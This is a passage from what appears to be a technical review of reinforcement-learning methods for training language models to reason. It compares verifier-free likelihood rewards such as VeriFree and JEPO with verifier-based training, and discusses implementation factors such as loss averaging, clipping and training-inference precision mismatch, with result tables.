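- A response in the wrong format, such as one without a box around its final answer, received −0.5.
- An answer lost 0.05 for each unit by which its length differed from the reference answer's, up to a maximum of 0.5.

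The length penalty affects training even on questions the model has already solved. If all eight answers to a prompt are right and one is four units too long, a plain 0/1 reward would make every advantage zero. With the penalty, the long answer gets a reward of 0.8, so its advantage is −0.175 and each of the others has an advantage of +0.025. The verifier arm therefore also learns to match the length of the reference answers.

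VeriFree is stricter about wording. In one example from the appendix, the model answers "Cepheid variables" and the reference is "cepheid variable stars". A judge that compares meaning would probably accept this, but VeriFree bases the trace's reward only on the probability of the reference wording. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes VeriFree as replacing the false positives of model verifiers with the false negatives of exact matching.

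The table gives the scores in per cent, with VeriFree first and the verifier arm second.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.9 / 47.0 | 63.5 / 63.0 | 67.2 / 65.9 |
| SuperGPQA | 24.8 / 24.5 | 35.1 / 34.3 | 38.0 / 37.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.3 / 36.4 | 42.4 / 44.4 | 44.4 / 43.9 |
| AIME24 | 10.7 / 8.4 | 16.9 / 15.6 | 25.2 / 17.8 |
| AMC | 37.5 / 42.5 | 65.0 / 57.5 | 67.5 / 57.5 |
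| GSM8K | 76.2 / 81.7 | 87.5 / 72.5 | 91.6 / 93.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.8 / 66.2 | 74.8 / 73.8 | 80.8 / 76.2 |
| Minerva Math | 21.0 / 30.5 | 25.4 / 24.6 | 30.5 / 39.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 / 29.8 | 44.9 / 45.9 | 50.2 / 41.8 |

The two arms are never more than 1.3 points apart on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the largest tests, which have about 12,000 and 26,000 questions. Most of the improvement over the base model is common to both arms. The 8B base model scored 59.8 on MMLU-Pro, and VeriFree added 7.4 points while the verifier arm added 6.1. At 1.7B, the verifier arm scores higher on six of the nine tests and ties on one, while VeriFree scores higher on seven at each of the larger sizes.

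The gaps on the small tests are much less stable. Zhou and colleagues scored GPQA-Diamond a second time with what appear to be the same settings, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. VeriFree's lead at 8B went from 0.5 points to 7.6. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, VeriFree trailed by 1.0 points. When they instead sampled ten answers per question, the two 8B arms were within about 0.8 points of each other in all four configurations. With repeated attempts, the verifier arm's lead on Minerva at 8B also fell from 8.5 points to 1.8, but VeriFree kept its lead on AIME24, 25.5 to 19.0.

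On a 3B model descended from Llama, VeriFree led the learned verifier by 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA and by 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond. Overall, VeriFree at least roughly matches a learned verifier in this pipeline without keeping a second model in memory. The evidence that it is better is weaker, and nearly all of it comes from models larger than 1.7B.

### Does lower variance explain the faster learning?

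On the 8B model, VeriFree's MMLU-Pro score rose faster than the verifier arm's over about 3,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to lower gradient variance, reasoning that both arms optimise the same expected reward. But the equivalence judgements and the two penalties make the expected rewards differ, and they report no gradient variance for either arm. The comparison is also based on only one curve per arm.

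One of their other experiments suggests that noise matters in this pipeline. When they removed the leave-one-out baseline from VeriFree on the 1.7B model, which makes the gradient estimate noisier without changing its expected value, final MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 3 points. But 1.7B is also the size at which VeriFree has no lead over the verifier arm. If noise from sampling answers were lowering the verifier arm's accuracy much, VeriFree should have been ahead there too.

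It is also unclear how much noise VeriFree removed, which depends on how strongly each trace determines the answer. During the 8B run, the average probability of the reference answer rose from roughly 0.15 to 0.40. If every trace gave 0.40, VeriFree removed all the variance of the 0/1 reward. But the average would also be 0.40 if 40% of traces gave 1 and the rest gave 0, and then VeriFree removed none. Recording the spread of the individual probabilities would narrow this down, and VeriFree already computes those probabilities.

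A more accurate reward could also explain the faster learning. *Checking the Checkers* cites results for RLPR, a related method that rewards the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. On general questions, this reward reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would get 0.5.) VeriFree's reward differs from RLPR's, but if the 1.5B verifier made mistakes on a similar scale, VeriFree could have learned faster because its reward was right more often.

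On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree's responses were also about 35% longer than the verifier arm's at 4B and 31% longer at 8B, but slightly shorter at 1.7B. VeriFree's accuracy lead appears at the same sizes as the longer responses. Longer reasoning may be how VeriFree improves accuracy, or it may be a side effect.

### JEPO and LaTRO in the VeriFree pipeline

Zhou and colleagues' comparison with JEPO and LaTRO is in an appendix. Their May 2025 preprint discussed both methods but had no experiments with them. In the appendix, they call the log-probability arm JEPO in the text and JLB in the table, and they give the single-sample form of its update.

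On the filtered web data, JEPO's responses gradually lost their reasoning tokens until almost only the answers remained. The trained model scored below the base model, and LaTRO showed a similar trend. Zhou and colleagues left these scores out of the paper. They suggest that the causes are noise in the web data and the full weight both methods give the reference answer even when it follows a bad reasoning trace.

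They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math12k, a cleaner set of 12,000 mathematics problems, with a rule-based verifier in the verifier arm. All four methods worked:

| Test | Base model | LaTRO | JEPO (single-sample) | Rule-based verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| AIME24 | 5.2 | 16.67 | 16.67 | 18.54 | 21.46 |
| AMC | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
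| Minerva | 29.4 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 42.65 | 42.65 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 50.07 | 50.22 |
| GSM8K | 73.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 92.57 |

The base model averages 45.0 over the six tests, LaTRO 55.6, JEPO 56.4, the rule-based verifier 58.4 and VeriFree 59.0. JEPO achieves about four-fifths of VeriFree's improvement over the base model. It trails VeriFree on every test, although the AMC gap is probably a single question, since AMC scores change in steps of 2.5 points.

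Zhou and colleagues normally run each of the 30 AIME24 questions 32 times, but JEPO and LaTRO both score 16.67 in the AIME24 row, which is exactly 5 out of 30. That could be a coincidence, or they may have scored these two methods with a single attempt per question.

In the same table, VeriFree's average lead over the rule-based verifier is only 0.6 points, and most of it comes from AIME24. With the learned verifier and the web data, the 4B arms had differed by 15 points on GSM8K and 7.5 on AMC. VeriFree avoids the noise of sampling answers in both experiments, so the variance claim alone does not explain why the large gaps disappeared. Mathematical traces may nearly determine the answer before the model writes it, which would leave VeriFree little noise to remove. Alternatively, the learned verifier and its penalties may have lowered the verifier arm's scores in the first experiment.

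It is hard to judge how fair the comparison was to JEPO, because Zhou and colleagues report no learning rate for any arm, no coefficients for JEPO or LaTRO, and no tuning. The web data contains only short answers. For such answers, Tang and colleagues kept the weight on the answer term at 0.01 or below, but Zhou and colleagues describe JEPO as giving every answer full weight. If they ran it that way, the weight was at least a hundred times higher than Tang and colleagues used.

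Tang and colleagues also subtract 10 from the reward of a badly formatted output, having found smaller penalties less stable, and apply the JEPO loss only to well-formatted outputs. Their KL penalty helps keep the format from collapsing too. Zhou and colleagues mention none of these safeguards for their JEPO arm.

Zhou and colleagues also write that methods of this kind consistently do worse than verifier-based training, citing an earlier paper by Tang and two co-authors. In Tang and colleagues' later experiments on the MATH dataset, multi-sample JEPO roughly matched verifier-based training on held-out problems, and only the single-sample form trailed. Zhou and colleagues' result is therefore evidence of, at most, a weakness in single-sample JEPO at settings they do not fully describe.

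### Likelihood rewards under one RLOO set-up

Kwiatkowski and colleagues proposed no new favourite to defend against VeriFree, although they did set out to study log-probability rewards in particular. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, with these arms:

- **Binary reward:** the sampled answer has to match the reference answer exactly.
- **Probability:** VeriFree's reward.
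- **Average probability:** the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens, as in RLPR.
- **Log-probability:** the reward of single-sample JEPO, with a second version that divides by the answer's length.
- **JEPO:** the multi-sample form, with four traces.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to give the reference answer directly, with no trace.

Two of the four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short mathematical answers. The other two, NuminaProof (about 50,000 proofs) and Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions with responses), have long answers that no simple program can check. All the reinforcement-learning arms used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 8 questions per step and at most 1,024 tokens per completion. Every arm except JEPO used the ordinary RLOO baseline, and JEPO used its own group-level version. The short-answer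 runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and the main long-answer runs had none.

The short-answer results below are averages over two seeds, with groups of 32. Each cell gives the greedy score, then the score with sampling at temperature 1.

| Model and data | Binary | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
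| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

The greedy scores are close. In three of the four rows, every likelihood-based reward beat the binary reward with groups of 32. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, both log-probability versions scored slightly below it, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood-based reward beat it.

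The binary and probability columns test VeriFree's estimator better than VeriFree's own main experiment does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used exact matching both to train the binary arm and to grade it, so apart from a formatting bonus, the two arms have the same objective, the sampled success rate. On that measure, the probability arm ties with the binary arm on Llama and trails it by about 2 points on Qwen. It leads on all four greedy scores, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. These are final scores, so they do not rule out faster early learning, but they provide little evidence that lower variance leads to a better model.

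Even this pair is not perfectly matched. The paper's main text describes the binary reward as 0 or 1, but the appendix gives it as 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The probability reward cannot exceed 1, so unless Kwiatkowski and colleagues rescaled the other rewards too, a KL coefficient of 0.001 gives the binary arm a penalty about a hundred times weaker, relative to its reward, than the probability arm's. Gradient clipping does not fix this, because it shrinks the reward and KL parts together.

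### Why sampling reverses the ranking

Log-probability training looks competitive with the binary reward under greedy decoding but poor under sampling. For Llama on MATH, it scores 43.3 against the binary reward's 42.7 with greedy decoding, and 34.7 against 41.4 with sampling. Across the four rows, switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowers the log-probability scores by 8.6 to 14.4 points and the binary-reward scores by at most 1.4.

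A small example shows why. Suppose that a certain kind of trace leaves two possible answers, 12 and 15, and that the reference answer is 12 in 60% of such problems. Nothing in the trace distinguishes the two cases. If the model answers 12 with probability $p$, its average log-probability reward is

$$0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.6$. Greedy decoding then always gives 12 and is right 60% of the time. Sampling is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. The average probability reward is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1$, so a model trained on it is right 60% of the time either way.

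The log-probability arm therefore learns to spread its probability over plausible answers, which lowers accuracy when the model samples but avoids confident mistakes. Perplexity measures the second effect, since it falls as the model gives the reference answer more probability. On Llama and MATH, perplexity was 2.2 for the log-probability arm, 7.1 for the probability arm, 13.9 for the binary arm and 2.6 for supervised fine-tuning. Training with the binary reward raised Qwen's perplexity on DeepScaleR from 13.1 to 34.9.

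Part of that difference comes from how Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate perplexity. They use one trace per question, which heavily penalizes a model whose traces vary in quality. Averaging over 32 traces lowers the probability arm's perplexity for Llama on MATH from 7.1 to about 3.7, which is still well above the log-probability arm's value of about 2.0 on the same measure.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 32

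Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the short-answer runs with groups of 4 and added multi-sample JEPO, which is harder to implement efficiently with large groups. The table gives greedy scores, with arrows from the score for groups of 4 to the score for groups of 32.

| Model and data | Binary | Probability | Log-probability | JEPO (multi-sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.1 → 42.7 | 40.5 → 44.2 | 40.6 → 43.3 | 43.2 |
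| Qwen, MATH | 53.2 → 55.9 | 54.6 → 56.5 | 51.7 → 56.8 | 54.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 26.2 → 28.6 | 27.0 → 31.8 | 28.9 → 32.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 → 38.3 | 37.6 → 38.7 | 36.2 → 37.9 | 37.0 |

According to the table's caption, the conclusions mirror those for groups of 32, but the comparison with the binary reward changes. The log-probability arm beats the binary arm in three of four rows with groups of 32 and in only one with groups of 4. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the log-probability scores on MATH with groups of 4 have a spread of about 2.6 points over two seeds. Still, a reader who saw only the small-group experiment would probably conclude that log-probability rewards are slightly worse than binary ones.

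Larger rollout groups provide another check on VeriFree's variance claim, because a less noisy estimator should benefit less from extra rollouts. On greedy scores, the probability arm gained more from the larger groups than the binary arm did, an average of 2.9 points compared with 1.5. On sampled scores, it gained slightly less, 4.6 compared with 5.1. These results don't clearly show that noise limited the binary arm more than the probability arm.

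The difference between the two forms of JEPO is more consistent. With groups of 4, the multi-sample form beat the plain log-probability reward on sampled accuracy in all four rows, by 3.5 to 6.2 points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues see no strong difference between the two under greedy decoding and conclude that the extra complexity is not worthwhile. That conclusion seems wrong for a model that will sample its answers, given the gains they report in sampled accuracy.

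### Long answers

The models learned nothing from the probability reward on proofs. The table gives the reference proof's average log-probability per token (closer to zero is better) and the average trace length. A five-token trace contains only formatting.

| Arm | Llama: log-probability | Llama: trace | Qwen: log-probability | Qwen: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.287 | 474 | −1.184 | 226 |
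| Probability | −1.286 | 470 | −1.186 | 225 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | 9 | −1.017 | 5 |
| JEPO (multi-sample) | −1.110 | 34 | −1.022 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.113 | 5 | −1.017 | 5 |

At a log-probability of −1.287 per token, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $e^{-129}$, or $10^{-56}$. If the reward is the probability itself, all rewards and advantages are therefore practically zero, whereas a log-probability reward still separates better traces from worse ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also recommends log-probability rewards for long references because exact-sequence probabilities can vanish.

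The results on Alpaca are more mixed. The probability reward worsened Llama's score from −1.349 to −1.577 but improved Qwen's from −1.397 to −1.298. The log-probability reward improved Qwen's score further, to −0.890. Some of Alpaca's responses may be short enough that their probabilities are not negligible.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the log-probability arm matches supervised fine-tuning on long answers because its traces have almost disappeared, which makes the two methods nearly the same. They found a likely cause of the shrinkage when they sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions from the untrained Llama model. Among traces for the same question, longer ones tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. RLOO compares traces for the same question, so it reinforces the shorter ones. On MATH, the correlation between length and plain probability was slightly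 positive, and the probability arm's traces did not shrink.

They tried to prevent the collapse with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for short traces. Both kept the traces longer but gave worse log-probabilities. They also prepared a model by training it on the reference answers with its own traces in place. Its traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model only matched supervised fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues, however, got JEPO to outperform supervised fine-tuning on proofs, with about ten times as much training, larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the collapse may not rule out better results.

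### What could explain the disagreement

The two papers report similar results on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found single-sample JEPO 1.6 points behind VeriFree on MATH-500. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the log-probability arm 0.9 points behind the probability arm on MATH with Llama and 0.4 points ahead with Qwen. Traces also shortened under log-probability rewards in both papers. The results differ more in whether trace length later recovered, which it did on MATH and DeepScaleR but never did on the web data.

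| | VeriFree pipeline | Likelihood-reward pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, instruction-tuned |
| Short-answer data | Web questions; math12k | MATH; DeepScaleR |
| Questions × rollouts per step | 16 × 8 | 8 × 32 or 8 × 4 |
| KL penalty | None | 0.001 on short answers |
| Token limit in training | 3,000 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | Not reported | $10^{-5}$ |
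| Decoding at test | Greedy, except AIME24 | Greedy and temperature 1 |
| Grading of mathematics | Equivalent answers accepted | Exact match |

Decoding can explain only part of the gap in scores. Zhou and colleagues' procedure uses temperature 1 only for AIME24, where JEPO has its largest deficit against VeriFree, 4.8 points. This fits the sampling penalty that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured. But JEPO also trails by 0.6 to 3.7 points on the five tests that use greedy decoding. Grading matters as well, because a log-probability reward strongly pushes the model towards the reference's exact wording, and an exact-match grader credits that wording. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the same method scores differently in papers that use different graders.

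The weight on the answer term probably did not cause the collapse by itself. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' loss also gives that term a weight of 1, and their traces recovered on short mathematical answers. Zhou and colleagues' JEPO arm also trained successfully on math12k. A weight of 1 may still be harmful when combined with the web data.

The choice of data looks more important. On MATH, the trained Llama model gave the reference answer an average log-probability of −0.79 with its traces, compared with −0.97 for supervised fine-tuning without traces. Reasoning raised the reward, so the objective favored restoring it after the early dip. On proofs, the figures with and without traces were nearly equal. The web data may be more like the proofs in this respect, since it includes recall questions such as which hazard class a skull-and-crossbones label belongs to. However, VeriFree kept its traces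 on the same web data, so if this explanation is right, the collapse comes from an interaction between the data and the objective.

The effect of the KL penalty is harder to separate from that of the data. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' main runs, traces recovered with a penalty and short answers, and vanished with no penalty and long answers. Zhou and colleagues used no KL penalty in their standard set-up, and their JEPO arm collapsed on web questions but not on math12k. If the math12k run also had no penalty, traces can survive on mathematics without one, but a penalty could still have affected whether they survived on noisier data.

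The starting model could also affect the results by changing this correlation between length and reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured it only for an instruction-tuned Llama model, and a Qwen3 base model may behave differently. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented VeriFree, RLPR and the log-probability reward on Llama and Mistral base models, using a shared set of 200,000 question-answer pairs. They report that their method beats earlier verifier-free methods and is less prone to collapse.

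Their framework, though, changes the methods it compares. It subtracts the reward of an empty trace, sets negative results to zero and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every trace scores worse than an empty one, they all receive zero and the reward no longer favours shorter traces. Wang and colleagues treat the older methods as special cases of this framework. If they ran those methods through the same steps, their version of the log-probability reward lacks the pressure that seems to have shortened the traces in the other two papers.

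Both papers' results may also not extend to longer traces. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that as traces get longer, the probability of the reference answer becomes less useful for distinguishing good traces from bad ones, and the variance of the reward shrinks. The two pipelines had limits of 3,000 and 1,024 tokens, so their results don't cover the much longer traces that current reasoning models produce.

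Four training runs would settle much of the disagreement. All four would use the log-probability reward and Zhou and colleagues' web data, starting from either a base or an instruction-tuned version of the same model, with or without a KL penalty of 0.001. If the traces disappeared in all four runs, the data would be the most likely cause. If they remained in some, comparing the runs would show whether the starting model or the KL penalty mattered.

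## Using the same algorithm and the same code

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained most of their arms with RLOO, which only specifies how to compute advantages. The training code also has to clip updates, average the loss, apply any penalties, choose a step size and sample the rollouts. A fixed-pipeline comparison uses the same rule for each of these steps in every arm. The rewards and rollouts still differ between arms, so the same setting can help one arm more than another.

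### The parts of the algorithm

| Component | A typical shared setting | Why its effect can differ between arms |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalisation | Divide by the standard deviation of the rewards | Closely bunched rewards produce a small divisor and so a large update |
| Clipping | Ignore a token once its probability has moved 20% in the desired direction | An arm that learns by raising rare tokens reaches the limit sooner |
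| Loss averaging | Average over each response, or over all tokens | The weight of a token depends on how long the arm's responses are |
| KL penalty | One coefficient | The penalty is weaker relative to larger rewards |
| Optimiser | Adam, with one learning rate | Noisier gradients lead to shorter average steps |
| Sampling engine | One program, temperature and number format | Rounding errors matter most for uncertain tokens and long responses |

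Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With a limit of 1.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 stops contributing once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping has no effect when each batch supplies only one update, as in Zhou and colleagues' pipeline, because the probabilities haven't changed when that update is computed.

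Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If the gradient has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average step is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+s^2}}.$$

This is 0.71 when $s=m$ and 0.32 when $s=3m$. An arm with a less noisy estimator therefore moves further per update at the same learning rate. That could explain part of a fast start like VeriFree's, and a higher learning rate for the other arm might remove that part of the lead.

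### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, averages over all tokens in the group at once. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong responses, and each pair has one response of 500 tokens and one of 2,000. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are $+0.5$ for the right responses and $-0.5$ for the wrong ones. The table gives the size of the weight on each token, in units of $10^{-5}$.

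| Averaging rule | 500-token response | 2,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then over responses (GRPO) | 25 | 6.25 |
| Over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 10 | 10 |
| Divide the sum by a constant, here 3,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 4.2 | 4.2 |

GRPO gives each token of the long wrong response a quarter of the penalty it gives each token of the short one. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that this trains the model to favor long responses among its wrong ones and short responses among its right ones.

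The division also changes the objective. If the baseline $b$ does not depend on the output being scored, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\Big],$$

with $b$ held at its current value. The model is in effect maximising $(R-b)/|o|$. Suppose it answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the baseline equals $p$, and right and wrong responses have lengths $L_r$ and $L_w$. The quantity in brackets then averages

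$$p(1-p)\Big(\frac{1}{L_r}-\frac{1}{L_w}\Big).$$

If the model could only lengthen all its responses to a prompt together, the two terms would cancel and length would not matter. They don't cancel when length is correlated with correctness. For example, if rambling attempts usually fail, dividing by length weakens the penalty for rambling.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH dataset with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, with similar accuracy. Removing the division by the standard deviation could have contributed to the difference, but judging from the algebra, removing the division by length is the more likely cause.

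They also inspected PPO's loss in five public codebases, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. All five divide it by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. To find out which rule a paper used, readers should therefore check the line of code that averages the loss.

Response averaging can favour either arm in a comparison of objectives. If VeriFree's 8B responses were 31% longer than the verifier arm's in training, as they were on MMLU-Pro, response averaging would give each VeriFree token about 24% less weight. That would hold VeriFree back if the extra length were in its right answers and protect it if it were in its wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using Dr. GRPO's length correction. Shorter traces already score better under a log-probability reward on proofs. Response averaging would also give each of their tokens more weight, which might speed up the collapse.

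With a constant divisor, the arm with longer responses also tends to have larger gradients, because the sum runs over more tokens. Many pipelines shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit, and that arm would exceed it more often.

### How much of PPO's lead came from the code

Researchers used to credit PPO's clipping rule for its improvement over TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The additions included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and initialising the networks in a particular way.

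One study tested four of the additions to PPO by training simulated walking robots with all 16 on-off combinations of them. Each combination had five random seeds and its own learning-rate search. Reward scaling, lowering the learning rate during training, and the initialisation all clearly affected the results, and PPO needed them to reach its highest rewards.

They then separated the effect of the additions from that of the algorithm by training PPO and TRPO both with and without them, using at least 80 trained agents for each estimate. Switching the additions on or off changed the reward much more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. The additions also changed how far the policy moved in each update, which clipping is supposed to control. The KL divergence between successive PPO policies tended to rise during training without the additions, but with them it peaked about halfway and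 then fell.

Several of the nine additions concern robot sensors or value networks and have no counterpart in GRPO, but the crossed design is still useful. Four runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its division by length, would show what each division does.

### Techniques that help in one setting and not in another

A shared codebase also lets researchers test small techniques one at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* for several techniques that earlier papers had recommended, sometimes contradicting one another. They are a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO, and their paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Tricks or Traps?*.

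All the experiments used one open-source framework, ROLL, with PPO's clipped loss and no critic (the value network that PPO normally trains). Each step used 8 rollouts for each of 128 prompts. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, and the token limit was usually about 8,000. The starting models were the 4B and 8B sizes of Qwen3, both as base models and as aligned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The training data were easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each, and the tests were six mathematics benchmarks.

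| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the standard deviation | Easy data, where it made training more stable | Hard data, where it made little difference |
| Clip-Higher: a looser upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it did little or lowered accuracy |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens | Base models, especially on harder data | Aligned models, where averaging within each response usually did better |
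| Overlong filtering: ignoring responses cut off at the token limit | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was small |

Loosening the clipping limit could not change the base models' results much, because only about 0.3% of their tokens reached it. Among aligned models, the best upper limit was 0.32 at 4B and 0.28 at 8B, so no single value was best even for two sizes of the same model.

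These interactions limit what comparing objectives on a fixed pipeline can establish. The gap between objectives in a paper that trains base models with token averaging might be different for aligned models, even with the same code.

The team then combined two techniques into Lite PPO. It normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of all 1,024 rewards in the batch, and it averages the loss over all tokens. On the base models, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO, which adds Clip-Higher, dynamic sampling and other changes to GRPO. The smaller model's accuracy kept rising under Lite PPO but peaked and then collapsed under the other two.

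The size of the lead is hard to judge because *Tricks or Traps?* reports accuracy curves but no table of final scores, and the published configuration lists one seed. The team also chose Lite PPO's two parts after testing techniques on the same base models and benchmarks, an advantage that GRPO and DAPO did not have. Their results suggest that token averaging would hurt Lite PPO on aligned models. Lite PPO also keeps a batch-wide standard deviation, although dividing by the standard deviation made training less stable on easy data in their earlier experiment.

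### When the sampling engine and the trainer disagree

Most training systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can give the same token different probabilities even though they load the same weights. For some tokens, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. The expected update is then

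$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{infer}}}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}(o\mid x)\big],$$

which is not the gradient of the expected reward under either engine. Their remedy is truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's contribution by $\pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$, with a cap so that a few extreme ratios don't dominate the update.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to rounding. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16, the usual format, and about 1.001 in FP16, an older format that also uses 16 bits. The training and inference engines calculate in different orders, so they round differently, and the errors build up along a response.

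One study tested algorithms on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on the training problems. In BF16, GRPO without its two normalisations peaked at 73% in the verl codebase and 84% in the Oat codebase before collapsing. Adding truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. In FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. The ranking in BF16 therefore seems to have depended mainly on how well each algorithm tolerated rounding errors.

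Qi and colleagues also had to fix a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO. A bug in one method's code affects only the arm that uses that method, so running both arms in one codebase does not guard against it.

A more direct test removed the mismatch and changed nothing else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and rose to 0.534 with VeXact. In smaller GRPO runs, training stayed stable with VeXact on all three seeds.

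Sharing both engines does not give every arm the same mismatch, partly because the arms differ in how confident their models are. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived the relation. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for a sampled token, $k$ the ratio $\pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the two engines' log-odds. Then

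$$k-1=(1-p)(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with $p=0.1$ and 1.006 for one with $p=0.99$. The measured size of $\varepsilon$ depended very little on confidence, so most of the distortion occurs at uncertain tokens. An arm whose traces stay varied will have more of these tokens than one whose traces have become predictable.

The correction can also be uneven. A cap of 2 on the ratio takes effect at $e^\varepsilon=2.1$ when $p=0.1$, but only at $e^\varepsilon=101$ when $p=0.99$. The cap therefore trims moderate disagreements on uncertain tokens but leaves much larger ones on confident tokens untouched.

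Response length matters because the errors accumulate. In the GRPO experiments with VeXact, vLLM's mismatch also distorted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages when the training engine recomputed the old probabilities. Verifier-free arms have a further source of error because their reward is a probability that one of the engines has to calculate, whereas a verifier's reward depends only on the text.

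The cause is disputed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) links the mismatch to gradient noise and to how the model changes during training, rather than treating it as a fixed numerical error. Its remedy lowers the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. The VeXact runs show that collapse needed a numerical difference in those settings, but noisy gradients could still make that difference grow. If they do, a low-variance estimator such as VeriFree's could do better in BF16 partly because it keeps the engines closer together, and some of its lead might disappear in FP16.

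Correcting the gradient does not fully solve the problem, because people use and test the model through the inference engine. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) points out that standard updates improve the training engine's version of the model. Researchers comparing objectives should at least record the mismatch between the two engines for each arm throughout training. Repeating the main pair of arms in FP16 would be a stronger check, though Qi and colleagues caution that FP16's narrower range could cause overflow in very large models.

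### When the algorithm is what the experiment compares

An experiment on PPO against GRPO cannot hold the algorithm fixed. It can only hold fixed the parts that both arms have.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with each method in verl. The only training task was the Countdown game, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Lian then tested the models on four general benchmarks, using the same test software and a 2,048-token limit. The scores are in per cent.

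| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
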